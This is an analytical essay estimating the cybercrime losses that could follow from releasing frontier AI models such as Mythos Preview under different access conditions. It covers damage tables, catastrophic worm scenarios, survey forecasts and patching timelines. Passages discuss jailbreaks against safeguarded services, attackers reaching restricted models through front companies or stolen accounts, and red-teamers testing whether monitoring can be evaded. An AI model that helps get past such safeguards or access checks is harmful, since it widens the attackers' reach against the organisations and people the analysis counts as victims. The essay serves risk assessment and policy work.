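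The human answers have problems too. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline they were shown. No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so even a careful answer is an opinion. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The exercise is useful mainly because it focuses disagreement on specific questions, such as whether AI raises the chance of running malicious code to 60% or 80%.

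The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. At the time of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench tasks, and the study treated a model that could solve all of them as a future possibility. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator.

### $67.9 billion a year from a Mythos-level model

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula to estimate what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack and then estimated how many extra attempts the model would cause.

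In the baseline, for example, criminals make 80 million phishing attempts a year. About 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, a total of $80 billion. Public access adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of those succeed. The added damage is 16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Added damage |
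|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
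| Zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion. The four low-skill types at the top account for $49.65 billion of it and the six skilled types for $18.25 billion.

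Only the two 60% figures come from a test of the model. They are Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and in a later round of tests it completed the whole attack in six of ten runs.

The calculation covers only the extra attempts. It leaves out any improvement by criminals who were already active, although they could use the model too. If they reached the success rates in the first six rows, the added damage would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for this improvement, but their table does not include it.

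The row for zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations adds only about $60 million, which is surprisingly little for the ability that made Anthropic restrict the model. The figure is low because it assumes that AI would attract less skilled newcomers to this kind of attack and that nearly all of them would fail. That assumption was defensible for Mythos Preview, but is much less so for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a break-in costs anything like the $168 it did in AISI's test, attackers would probably make more than 125 extra attempts a year.

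If the newcomers succeeded 20% of the time, as existing attackers do in the baseline, the row would total $1.25 billion. If the number of attempts also doubled, the total would be $25 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that automated attacks could push the number of attempts above their figures.

### The multiplier for each release condition

The $67.9 billion figure applies to public access without strong filters. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the damage from each type of attack by a number that depends on the attacker's skill.

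| Release condition | Multiplier, least to most skilled attackers | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 for all | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier is the product of four factors, plus an allowance for leaks such as stolen weights. The factors are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how much work they can get out of it, and the chance that the developer fails to notice.

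Under trusted access, only about 1% of amateurs would pass the identity checks, but nearly all state hackers would, because they can pose as a legitimate company. The multiplier is therefore about 100 times as high for state hackers as for amateurs. Open weights have a multiplier of 2 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's Fable models pass sensitive requests to a weaker model, so they belong in the row with safety filters. But the multipliers in that row are guesses about filters in general, and a good filter could cut the damage by much more than half.

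To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). A $500 million limit would require cutting it to 0.74%. Blocking every low-skill attacker would not be nearly enough, because skilled attackers account for 27% of the total. The safety filters in the table reduce exposure to 58% of the public-access level, and trusted access reduces it to about 0.5%.

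The 1.5% limit depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. A developer could allow about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the low end of GovAI's range, but only about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

### Checking the inputs

Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameters as their own priors, starting guesses that better evidence should replace. They chose the baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so if one row is too high, another must be too low. A correct total is therefore not evidence that any individual row is right.

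Some of the rows can't be right. The baseline assumes 12 attempts a year at a national-scale compromise, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10 billion from each success. That implies an average of 1.2 successful attacks a year on the scale of NotPetya. The baseline also assumes six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, with a loss of $3 billion from each.

The ransomware rows imply 125,000 successful attacks a year. Murray and colleagues cite one count of about 2,500 in the first quarter of 2025, or about 10,000 a year. Many victims don't report attacks, but that count would have to miss more than nine in ten for the 125,000 to be right. The baseline also spreads $100 billion of defence spending over the ten types, as if each break-in had caused part of it. Leaving that spending out would reduce every figure by a fifth and bring the $67.9 billion down to about $54 billion.

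A more serious problem is that the result depends little on the model's hacking ability. If the score on AISI's network had been zero out of ten, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because the low-skill rows don't use the score. By this arithmetic, GPT-4o would have added nearly $50 billion a year in losses. The calculation compares a world with Mythos Preview to one with no useful AI. Compared with a world that already had weaker public models, Mythos Preview adds only $18 billion by the same table.

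That $18 billion relies on the 60% success rate, which is uncertain. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the two rows that use it between $8 billion and $26 billion. Success on a small, undefended test network also doesn't establish that an attack would succeed against a company. The test sets the attacker's way into the network in advance. If real attackers found a way in 60% of the time, as in the ransomware scenario, the overall success rate would drop to 36% and the damage from skilled attacks to about $11 billion.

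Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same success rate by multiplying stage probabilities from the ransomware study. They got 8.4%, a seventh of the test result, and leave the gap unexplained. Part of the explanation is that the borrowed probabilities describe criminals without AI, so they should be compared with the baseline success rate for attacks on large firms, which is 50% in the table. That comparison is also awkward, because large firms are usually harder to break into than the small ones in the ransomware study. Using 8.4% for the extra attempts would reduce the total to $52.4 billion, a modest change only because the low-skill rows are so large.

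The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, while the $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident. Almost all of the total comes from attacks that cost $4 million or less. Only the last two rows of the table have an average loss above $1 billion, and together they add about one successful attack every 380 years. The true risk of a $1 billion incident is higher, because an attack through a software supplier could also pass that amount if it went much worse than average. Still, the yearly total could be $67.9 billion even if the chance of any one catastrophe were low. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as a rough marker for the yearly figure.

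### Which results hold up

Public access to a Mythos-level model would probably add more than $1 billion a year in damage, before subtracting anything that defenders prevent with the same model. That is a rise of only 0.2% on the $500 billion baseline. The estimated increase is $13.6 billion with the lowest baseline, and $18.25 billion without any low-skill attacks. Combining the lowest baseline, no low-skill damage and the 8.4% success rate reduces it to about $550 million. A total that low seems unlikely, particularly since the calculation ignores any improvement by existing criminals.

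This result is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o would also have crossed the threshold, so the threshold is no use for deciding which models to restrict. Anterola and colleagues propose a different trigger for extra safeguards: a model that completes the whole attack on AISI's network at least once, within a fixed computing budget and a fixed number of trials. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures, so flaws in those figures don't affect it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview met it in April 2026, the first models to do so.

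The order of the release conditions by expected damage is also fairly reliable, because each step from internal use to open weights lets more people do more with the model. But the evidence doesn't establish the ratios between them. Open weights might cause twice as much damage as public access, or five times as much, and for a developer choosing between the two, that difference matters more than the order.

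The conclusion that trusted access would add less than $1 billion in damage is the least certain. It assumes that skilled criminals get 0.9% of the use they would get from a public service. At 4.7%, with everything else unchanged, the added damage reaches $1 billion. Criminals could reach that level through front companies, bribed employees or stolen accounts, and Britain's cyber agency has already seen attackers use illegally resold access to AI models. A developer could measure much of this risk by hiring testers to apply under false identities, break into customers' accounts and try to get past the monitoring.

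## Estimating the loss from one catastrophic attack

The $67.9 billion estimate consists almost entirely of relatively small losses, more than two million of them a year. With that many, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and the total in any one year would be close to the average. An attack that costs $100 billion is different because it doesn't happen in most years.

Two imaginary AI models could each have expected damage of $1 billion a year but carry very different risks. Attackers use the first to cause 10,000 losses of $100,000 every year. The second gives them a 1% chance each year of causing a single loss of $100 billion. The second model has a 90% chance of going ten years without causing any loss, and anyone who judged it by that record would think it harmless, even though an attack would cause 100 times the expected annual damage.

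Expected annual damage is the right figure for comparing the cost of two policies over many years. An insurer or a finance ministry also needs a worst case, the largest loss that seems plausible, to know how much it might have to pay at once. A worst case doesn't come with a probability, so nobody can include it in a yearly total without first estimating how often it would happen.

### Two attacks in 16 years

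Halstead and Righetti estimated both figures for one kind of attack, a worm that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data on a large number of machines. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms of 2017, were of this kind and cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. No other such worm did $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. Counting that period as 16 years gives a base rate, meaning the frequency and cost of past attacks:

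2 attacks ÷ 16 years ≈ 13% a year

($1 billion + $10 billion) ÷ 16 years ≈ $0.7 billion a year

Halstead and Righetti describe the second figure as on the order of $1 billion. Both figures are uncertain. Two attacks in 16 years are compatible with a true rate from one attack every 66 years to nearly one every two years. The two attacks were also hardly independent, since both used the same leaked exploits and came within about two months of the leak, so one could reasonably count them as a single event. The cost figure depends even more on a single case, because NotPetya accounts for ten-elevenths of it.

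A short record is also likely to miss the worst events. If a $100 billion worm had a 2% chance of striking each year, a 16-year record would have a 72% chance of containing none. If one had struck in those 16 years, the average loss would be about $7 billion a year, ten times the average without it.

### How much worse the 2017 worms could have been

The losses in 2017 were limited partly by luck. WannaCry had a kill switch that stopped it from encrypting files if a certain web address existed. A security researcher noticed the address in the code and registered it about seven hours into the attack. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and it reached other countries largely by accident. Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw before both attacks, so many machines were already safe. No machines would have been patched against a worm that used a zero-day vulnerability.

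Halstead and Righetti estimated in four ways what a worse version of WannaCry would have cost in 2017. For the first estimate, they assumed that the worm had no kill switch, that nobody had installed the patch, and that infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours, as they had until the researcher stepped in. They also assumed that damage rises in proportion to infections.

| Extra hours of spread | Machines infected | Damage |
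|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real attack) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

The table stops at 13 hours because only about 400 million computers ran a version of Windows that WannaCry could infect. It starts from a loss of $2 billion, twice Halstead and Righetti's preferred figure for the real attack. Using their $1 billion would halve the loss in every row, but that matters little because two more hours of spread triple the loss.

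Halstead and Righetti don't believe the bottom rows. Infections can't keep doubling at the same pace, because the worm increasingly reaches machines it has already infected. They expect the spread to slow sharply once a third to a half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Companies would also be disconnecting their systems and installing the patch. An attacker could get around that by having the worm spread quietly and do its damage later, though such a worm is harder to write. Overall, they think the defenders' response makes a loss above $200 billion less plausible.

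Damage also rises more slowly than the number of infected computers. A company with a tenth of its computers encrypted may already have to close, so losing the rest adds much less damage. Cleaning 100 million machines costs less than a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because the same methods work on all of them. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti consider even losses above $100 billion less plausible, though they call this a subjective guess.

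The second method scales up the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost his country 0.5% of its GDP. The same share of the world's 2017 output, $81.7 trillion, is about $408 billion. This estimate relies on the minister's claim, which is doubtful, and assumes that a worm would hit every country as hard as NotPetya hit Ukraine, its intended target.

The third method counts destroyed computers. If a worm ruined 5% of the world's two billion computers, the share that a Ukrainian official reported for his country, 100 million would be lost. Halstead and Righetti assume that each costs $500 to replace and give the total as $25 billion, but 100 million computers at that price come to $50 billion. Both figures understate the whole loss because they count only new hardware.

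### The Lloyd's scenarios and the $150 billion limit

The fourth method uses Lloyd's 2019 "Bashe" ransomware scenario and two larger versions of it. In each, an employee opens an email attachment containing a worm. The worm then encrypts other machines on the company's network and emails itself to everyone in their address books.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices with the targeted software | 43% | 97% | 97% |
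| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss to other firms | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

In X1, the most expensive scenario, the worm also deletes backups. Halstead and Righetti think S1 most closely matches a worst-case WannaCry, which could have infected about 20% of the world's computers.

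The Lloyd's totals are far below the trillions in the doubling table, mainly because the Lloyd's worm infects only 2% to 4% of the world's computers. Lloyd's consulted specialists and concluded that a worm infects a limited share of each company's machines, 10% to 20% in most industries. The cost per machine is also lower, about $2,800 in S1 compared with about $8,700 in the table, but even at $2,800 each, infecting 400 million machines would still cost $1.1 trillion.

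That limit may be too low. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and every Windows system in an American hospital network, and WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica. A worm that spreads without anyone opening an attachment could also reach more companies than one that travels by email. Lloyd's doesn't fully explain how it estimated the length of the shutdowns or the losses to other firms. Its scenarios are still better documented than the other three methods, but by less than their detail suggests.

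Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. They think the same worm would do less damage now. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected. Modern security software also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting thousands of others, so it can sometimes stop a worm that nobody has seen before. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the 2017 worst case as close to the worst that is feasible today and use $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

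The argument against a loss of trillions of dollars is good, because it relies on how worms spread and how companies lose money. The argument for $150 billion specifically is much weaker, because two of the three Lloyd's scenarios exceed it, and Halstead and Righetti say that judging modern defences properly would require classified knowledge of the best attacks. The $150 billion figure is best read as a loss that a worm would be unlikely to exceed.

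Their estimate also excludes worms that change their own code as they spread. Researchers at the University of Toronto reported in June that they had built one, according to Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026). It uses AI to look for a different weakness in each machine it reaches, and in a week it broke into nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network. Patching a single flaw wouldn't stop it, which removes one of the main reasons to expect an outbreak to end quickly. But it spread more slowly than WannaCry, and defenders would have had time to react.

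### Who could release such a worm, and who would

Converting a worst case into expected annual damage requires an estimate of the chance that somebody carries it out. Halstead and Righetti split this chance into capability and willingness. They argue that capability depends mostly on what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives administrator rights or better, and works on more than ten million machines.

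Elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who resell them, usually to governments, offer $1 million to $9 million for one. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for an exploit of roughly this kind against Android phones and received no viable entries in six months. The best evidence that this scarcity is the main limit on destructive attacks comes from 2017. Somebody leaked several such exploits for free in April, and by the end of June two states had used them in destructive worms.

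An attacker needs more than an elite exploit to launch a major worm. Thousands of hackers could have downloaded the same leaked tools, yet no individual or criminal gang used them to launch one. Halstead and Righetti give a professional hacker working alone a 1% to 20% chance of completing the rest of the work within a year, even with an elite exploit.

The next table shows which groups Halstead and Righetti estimate can already do everything from finding the flaw to releasing the worm. The last three columns give estimates of willingness, the chance that at least one member of the group would release such a worm within a year if able to. These estimates come from Halstead and Righetti, the median expert in their survey, and the median superforecaster in it. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

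| Group | Members | Already capable | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | About 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 0% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Smaller cyber powers, such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 5% to 60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
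| Leading states | About 5 | 90% to 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Few groups that can build a destructive worm want to release one, and the groups most willing to do so lack the skill. An AI model that writes exploits as well as the best hackers would remove much of this protection by giving those groups the skill.

There is fairly good evidence that some individuals are willing to launch destructive attacks. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individuals released four to nine worms that seem to have been meant purely to destroy. ILOVEYOU, a worm from 2000, infected about 50 million machines.

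Opinions differ most about criminal gangs, and the evidence favors Halstead and Righetti's view. A worm attracts a lot of police attention and brings in little money. WannaCry collected about $250,000 in ransoms, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack. In 2008 a Ukrainian gang infected about ten million machines with a worm called Conficker and then never used it for a major attack, because it had attracted too much attention. The superforecasters' 90% is hard to reconcile with that history. But the same row includes terrorist groups, and the absence of past attacks doesn't show what they would do with an ability they have never had.

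The experts' figure for leading states also looks too high. If those states are almost certainly able to release a destructive worm, a 35% chance each year that one is willing to would mean an attack about every three years, but there has been only one since 2009.

### How the model turns these chances into dollars

For each group, the chance of an attack within the year is capability times willingness. If p₁ to p₅ are these chances for the five groups, then

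chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one group does not attack, so their product is the chance that nobody does. Subtracting that product from one gives the chance of at least one attack in a year. Adding the five groups' chances of attacking would count a year with two attackers twice. The expected annual damage is the chance of at least one attack multiplied by the loss from an attack.

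This example uses the willingness figures from the authors' column and assumes capability is 1% for the gangs, 30% for the smaller cyber powers and 95% for the leading states. The chance of an attack is then about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. If the average loss is $40 billion, expected annual damage is $1.6 billion.

Now suppose a released model writes elite exploits for professional hackers working alone, and they have a 10% chance of managing everything else an attack requires. If there is an 85% chance that they are willing to attack, their chance of attacking rises from zero to 8.5%. The chance of at least one attack rises to about 12%, and expected annual damage rises to $4.9 billion. The marginal damage from the release is about $3.3 billion a year.

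Halstead and Righetti did this calculation with ranges instead of single numbers and estimated the marginal damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They counted only the first major worm, and saw no good way to estimate how much it might lead companies to improve their defences or other hackers to copy it.

The study is inconsistent about the lower end of its range for the loss from an attack, which is $10 billion in the discussion of worst cases but $1 billion in the calculation. With an upper end of $150 billion, the geometric midpoint (as many times above the bottom as it is below the top) is about $39 billion in the first case and $12 billion in the second. The uncertainty in the result is wide enough to cover this difference, but the middle of the estimate could shift by a factor of three depending on which lower end is used.

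A deeper problem is that the formula omits the number of people in each group, which Halstead and Righetti say they would now add. Suppose 25% of professional hackers can build an elite exploit with the model's help, and each of those has a 10% chance of managing the rest of the attack. Then any one hacker has a 2.5% chance of being fully capable. If only one hacker in the world wants to release a destructive worm, the chance of an attack is 2.5%. If a hundred want to, and their chances are independent, it is 92%. Asking only whether at least one hacker is willing would not distinguish these cases. Since there are at least 10,000 professional hackers, the number who are willing could affect the estimate more than any other input, and no one has measured it.

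### What the experts and superforecasters predicted

Halstead and Righetti ran this small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, inviting 33 people and paying them about $700 each on average. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In a second round in December and January, 13 superforecasters and only four experts replied. The experts were people the team could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other.

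They answered most questions twice, first assuming no further progress in AI and then assuming a specific advance. In the second case, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable a quarter of professional hackers working alone to build elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The models have open weights and no safeguards. These are the median answers for 2026:

| | No further AI progress | With the advance |
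|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The first two rows agree fairly well with the calculation in the previous section. Raising the chance of a loss of at least $10 billion by 29 percentage points adds at least $2.9 billion to expected annual damage, and raising it by 10 points adds at least $1 billion. The starting probabilities are also believable, because one attack of that size in 16 years is a rate of about 6% a year, which is close to the superforecasters' figure and half the experts'.

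The last two rows are harder to accept, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the figures without AI progress implausible. An expected loss of $10 billion to $15 billion a year is at least ten times what the historical record implies. They argue that smaller worms can't explain the difference, because worms spread exponentially and so the largest few should cause most of the damage.

The survey's method may explain part of it. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of yearly damage, and the team multiplied each probability by a loss within the range. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the damage would be between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $200 million to the expected loss. The median probability of a loss between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.095%, which adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion.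 A chance of less than one in a thousand therefore adds more than the historical average, and it concerns losses that Halstead and Righetti had rejected as too high. People are bad at telling a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and confusing the two here can change the estimate by billions of dollars a year.

The increases are more useful than the totals. Both groups expected the advance to multiply the damage by about three to five. Applied to the historical average of about $1 billion a year, that gives a marginal damage of $2 billion to $4 billion a year. This falls within the range from the risk model, which is reassuring, but the two estimates aren't independent because the same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same summary.

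All these figures apply only if the released model has the supposed ability. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected marginal damage is half as large. In 2025 the median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster thought 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both years for each group). Mythos Preview appeared a few months after the study's second round, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative. They can't rule out that a Mythos-level model with open weights and no safeguards would reach this level.

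The evidence available by mid-2026 came close to meeting the condition. Mythos Preview had written an exploit that took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the exploit to count as elite. Experts at Anthropic also got this result with a very large computing budget, while the condition concerns an ordinary professional working alone. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a well-defended simulated company for $168, so the budget now seems less of an obstacle. But that test measured entry into one company's network, and a worm needs an exploit that works on millions of machines.

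### What one worm adds to the yearly total

Anterola and colleagues' table in the previous section includes national-scale attacks, each causing a loss of $10 billion. Under public access, these add about $2.4 million a year to the estimate, several hundred times less than the lowest figure from the worm study. The gap comes almost entirely from assumptions about newcomers. Anterola and colleagues assume that newcomers make one extra attempt every four years, with a 0.1% chance of success. Halstead and Righetti assume a model that gives thousands of people the hardest part of the attack. If the released model can do that, the $2.4 million estimate is much too low.

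Including catastrophic worms would hardly change the estimated yearly total. The worm study assumes open weights, for which Anterola and colleagues estimated $135.8 billion a year in added damage. Adding $1 billion to $10 billion a year for worms would raise that estimate by 1% to 7%, well within its margin of error. But in a year when a $150 billion worm struck, the loss would more than double. An estimate of average damage can therefore leave out catastrophic worms and still be nearly right, but it won't help anyone plan for a year when one strikes.

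### Open weights, safeguards or a head start

In the first round, Halstead and Righetti also asked how a model's release method would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, comparing open weights without safeguards to two alternatives.

Under the first, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service that refuses to find flaws or write exploits. Five testers can't find a general jailbreak in a week, but ten can find one in two months. The developer aims to fix any new jailbreak within two weeks.

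Under the second, the public gets the same safeguarded service for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers have the model without restrictions. Then the developer publishes the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Several thought that safeguards would mainly stop hackers working alone, because skilled groups would get around them. This may be less of a weakness than it seems, because lone hackers' new ability matters most in the paper's version of the risk model. Others worried that a skilled group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to everyone else, including the lone hackers whom the safeguards had stopped.

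Many respondents thought four months was too short because defenders would have so many flaws to find and patch. Some added that publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit, because attackers could keep using the model for years. Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the start of this plan, but it includes more defenders and doesn't promise to publish the weights.

The survey probably overstates the lasting value of one developer's safeguards. Its description of the safeguarded service told respondents to assume that no open-weight model was better than the best one available in August 2024, so a hacker who couldn't get past the safeguards would have no comparable model to switch to. But the best open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones, so one developer's safeguards delay the risk more than they prevent it. The delay still has some value if defenders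 use it.

### A week without power for 100 million people

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates how large a blackout would have to be to cause $100 billion of damage. About 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, at a cost of about $143 per person per day. That is around 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

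*Business Blackout*, an older scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates a larger loss. Hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, D.C., according to Insurance Journal. SecurityBrief puts the total loss at about $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in an extreme version. At GovAI's implied daily cost, a blackout affecting that many people would have to last about 18 days to cause a $243 billion loss. The two scenarios may assume different lengths of blackout or different losses per day, but both require a far larger attack than any so far.

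GovAI considered two ways to attack the power grid. Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads across the grid and then keep the power from coming back. Either would take many different skills and coordinated attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets. A worm avoids most of this work because it copies itself. Its technical bottleneck is a single elite exploit, which can be enough for millions of machines. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, also considers a large-scale attack on the grid extremely difficult.

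A model that only writes better exploits would therefore raise the risk of a $100 billion worm more than the risk of a $100 billion blackout. The leading states may already have the staff and organisation to cause such a blackout, but outside a war they have strong reasons to fear retaliation. Less skilled groups would need AI that could run much of the operation for them. GovAI expects that a model capable of that would pose more serious dangers in other areas, so it doubts that developers should adopt costly safeguards specifically against a $100 billion blackout. It considers a $10 billion attack on the grid much easier and suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for requiring extra safeguards.

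## Damage that would have happened anyway, and damage that defenders prevent

The $67.9 billion estimate counts what attackers would do with a Mythos-level model. It ignores the rival models that would soon let them do the same things, and it assumes that defenders gain nothing. Net damage corrects for both:

net damage = loss from attacks made with the model − loss that other models would have enabled anyway − loss that defenders prevent with the model

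The marginal damage is the damage criminals do with the model minus the damage they would have done anyway with other models. Suppose criminals use the model to break into a hospital in March, which costs the hospital $2 million. If they would have done the same in March with a rival's model, the release added no damage. The same test applies to defenders, though this is easy to forget. If a bank uses the model to fix a flaw through which thieves would have taken $5 million, that $5 million counts as a benefit of the release only if the bank couldn't have found the flaw in time with another model.

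### A release that brings the damage forward by six months

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on 1 January, and attackers use the model to cause losses of $5 billion a month. A rival was going to publish an equally capable model on 1 July regardless. Over two years, attackers cause $120 billion of losses. Without the January release, they would still have caused $90 billion, starting in July, so the marginal damage from that release is $30 billion, a quarter of the total.

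This estimate also includes defenders' use of the models. We assume that repairs take about six months to have much effect, and that after a year defenders prevent slightly more damage than attackers add. The table shows the change in losses compared with a world that has neither model.

| Period | With the January release | With only the July release | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
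| January to June | +$30 billion | $0 | +$30 billion | +$30 billion |
| July to December | +$10 billion | +$30 billion | −$20 billion | +$10 billion |
| January to June, second year | −$5 billion | +$10 billion | −$15 billion | −$5 billion |
| July to December, second year | −$5 billion | −$5 billion | $0 | −$5 billion |

The January release brings everything forward by six months, including the repairs. If we stop counting in June, the net damage is $30 billion, but over two years there is a small net benefit. The long-run total has the same sign as the long-run effect of such models. If attackers still added $5 billion of damage every six months after the first year, the total would end at $5 billion of net damage.

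Counting damage this way can leave no developer responsible for it. If two developers publish equivalent models on the same day, neither release causes any marginal damage, yet together they cost the world $60 billion a year. Under its safety rules, OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account through marginal risk, as Anterola and colleagues note, while Anthropic has called safety a collective action problem. A developer predicting the effect of its own decision should subtract the damage its rivals would cause anyway, but a government writing one rule for all developers shouldn't, because the rule would bind the rivals as well.

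How much damage to subtract depends on how far ahead of the trend the released model is. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, puts Mythos Preview only slightly above the trend. The model scored 93% on a benchmark where the best models at the start of 2026 had scored about 80%. But an outside analysis cited by Anterola and colleagues put it about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, while its lead in finding flaws was less clear. A release in April would therefore have advanced attackers' ability to write exploits more than their ability to find flaws.

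For open weights, the right comparison is with the next equally good open-weight model. Anterola and colleagues estimated that an open-weight release would cause $135.8 billion in damage a year. If an equal open model followed four to seven months later, the lag that Britain's AI Security Institute measured in mid-2026, the marginal damage would be about $45 billion to $79 billion. If the next one took a year, the marginal damage would be the full $135.8 billion.

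### Why the first months are the worst

Whether a release does net harm depends largely on how quickly each side can act on what the model finds. Halstead and Righetti went through the steps for computer worms. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and vendors write patches. But it does much less to get patches installed, because owners have to restart their machines and companies have to test whether an update will break something.

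Attackers have no comparable delay. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It finished the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out.

Good data on patching are scarce. These are the figures that Halstead and Righetti collected:

| Software and period | How quickly users installed patches |
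|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008 to 2014 | Half of users after about 100 days (15 to 268, depending on the program) |
| Windows 10, figure from 2020 | 90% after a week |
| Windows, figure from 2021 | 80% to 90% after a month |
| Microsoft Exchange email servers, 2021 | 80% after 10 days, over 92% after 23 days |

Exchange users probably patched faster than usual, because attackers were already exploiting those flaws and this was widely known. Halstead and Righetti think it now takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of widely used software to install a patch. They therefore expect a more capable model to increase the risk during that period, unless governments or vendors find a way to speed up patching.

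The users who are slowest to install patches matter even when they are a small percentage of the total. If 90% of a billion machines have a patch, 100 million don't, which is several hundred times as many as WannaCry infected. Some machines never get a patch. In 2025, four years after the discovery of a dangerous flaw in the logging tool Log4j, 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

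Over a longer period, defenders may gain the advantage, because a vendor can search its code for flaws before attackers can. Apple and Google release new versions of their operating systems about once a year. Halstead and Righetti think defenders would start to benefit 6 to 12 months after a model's release, as software that vendors have checked with AI replaces older versions.

How much defenders benefit depends partly on whether they find the same flaws as attackers. If both run the same model on the same code and get the same list, every repair removes a flaw that attackers could have used. But if different instructions produce different lists, a vendor can fix a thousand flaws without fixing any that attackers found.

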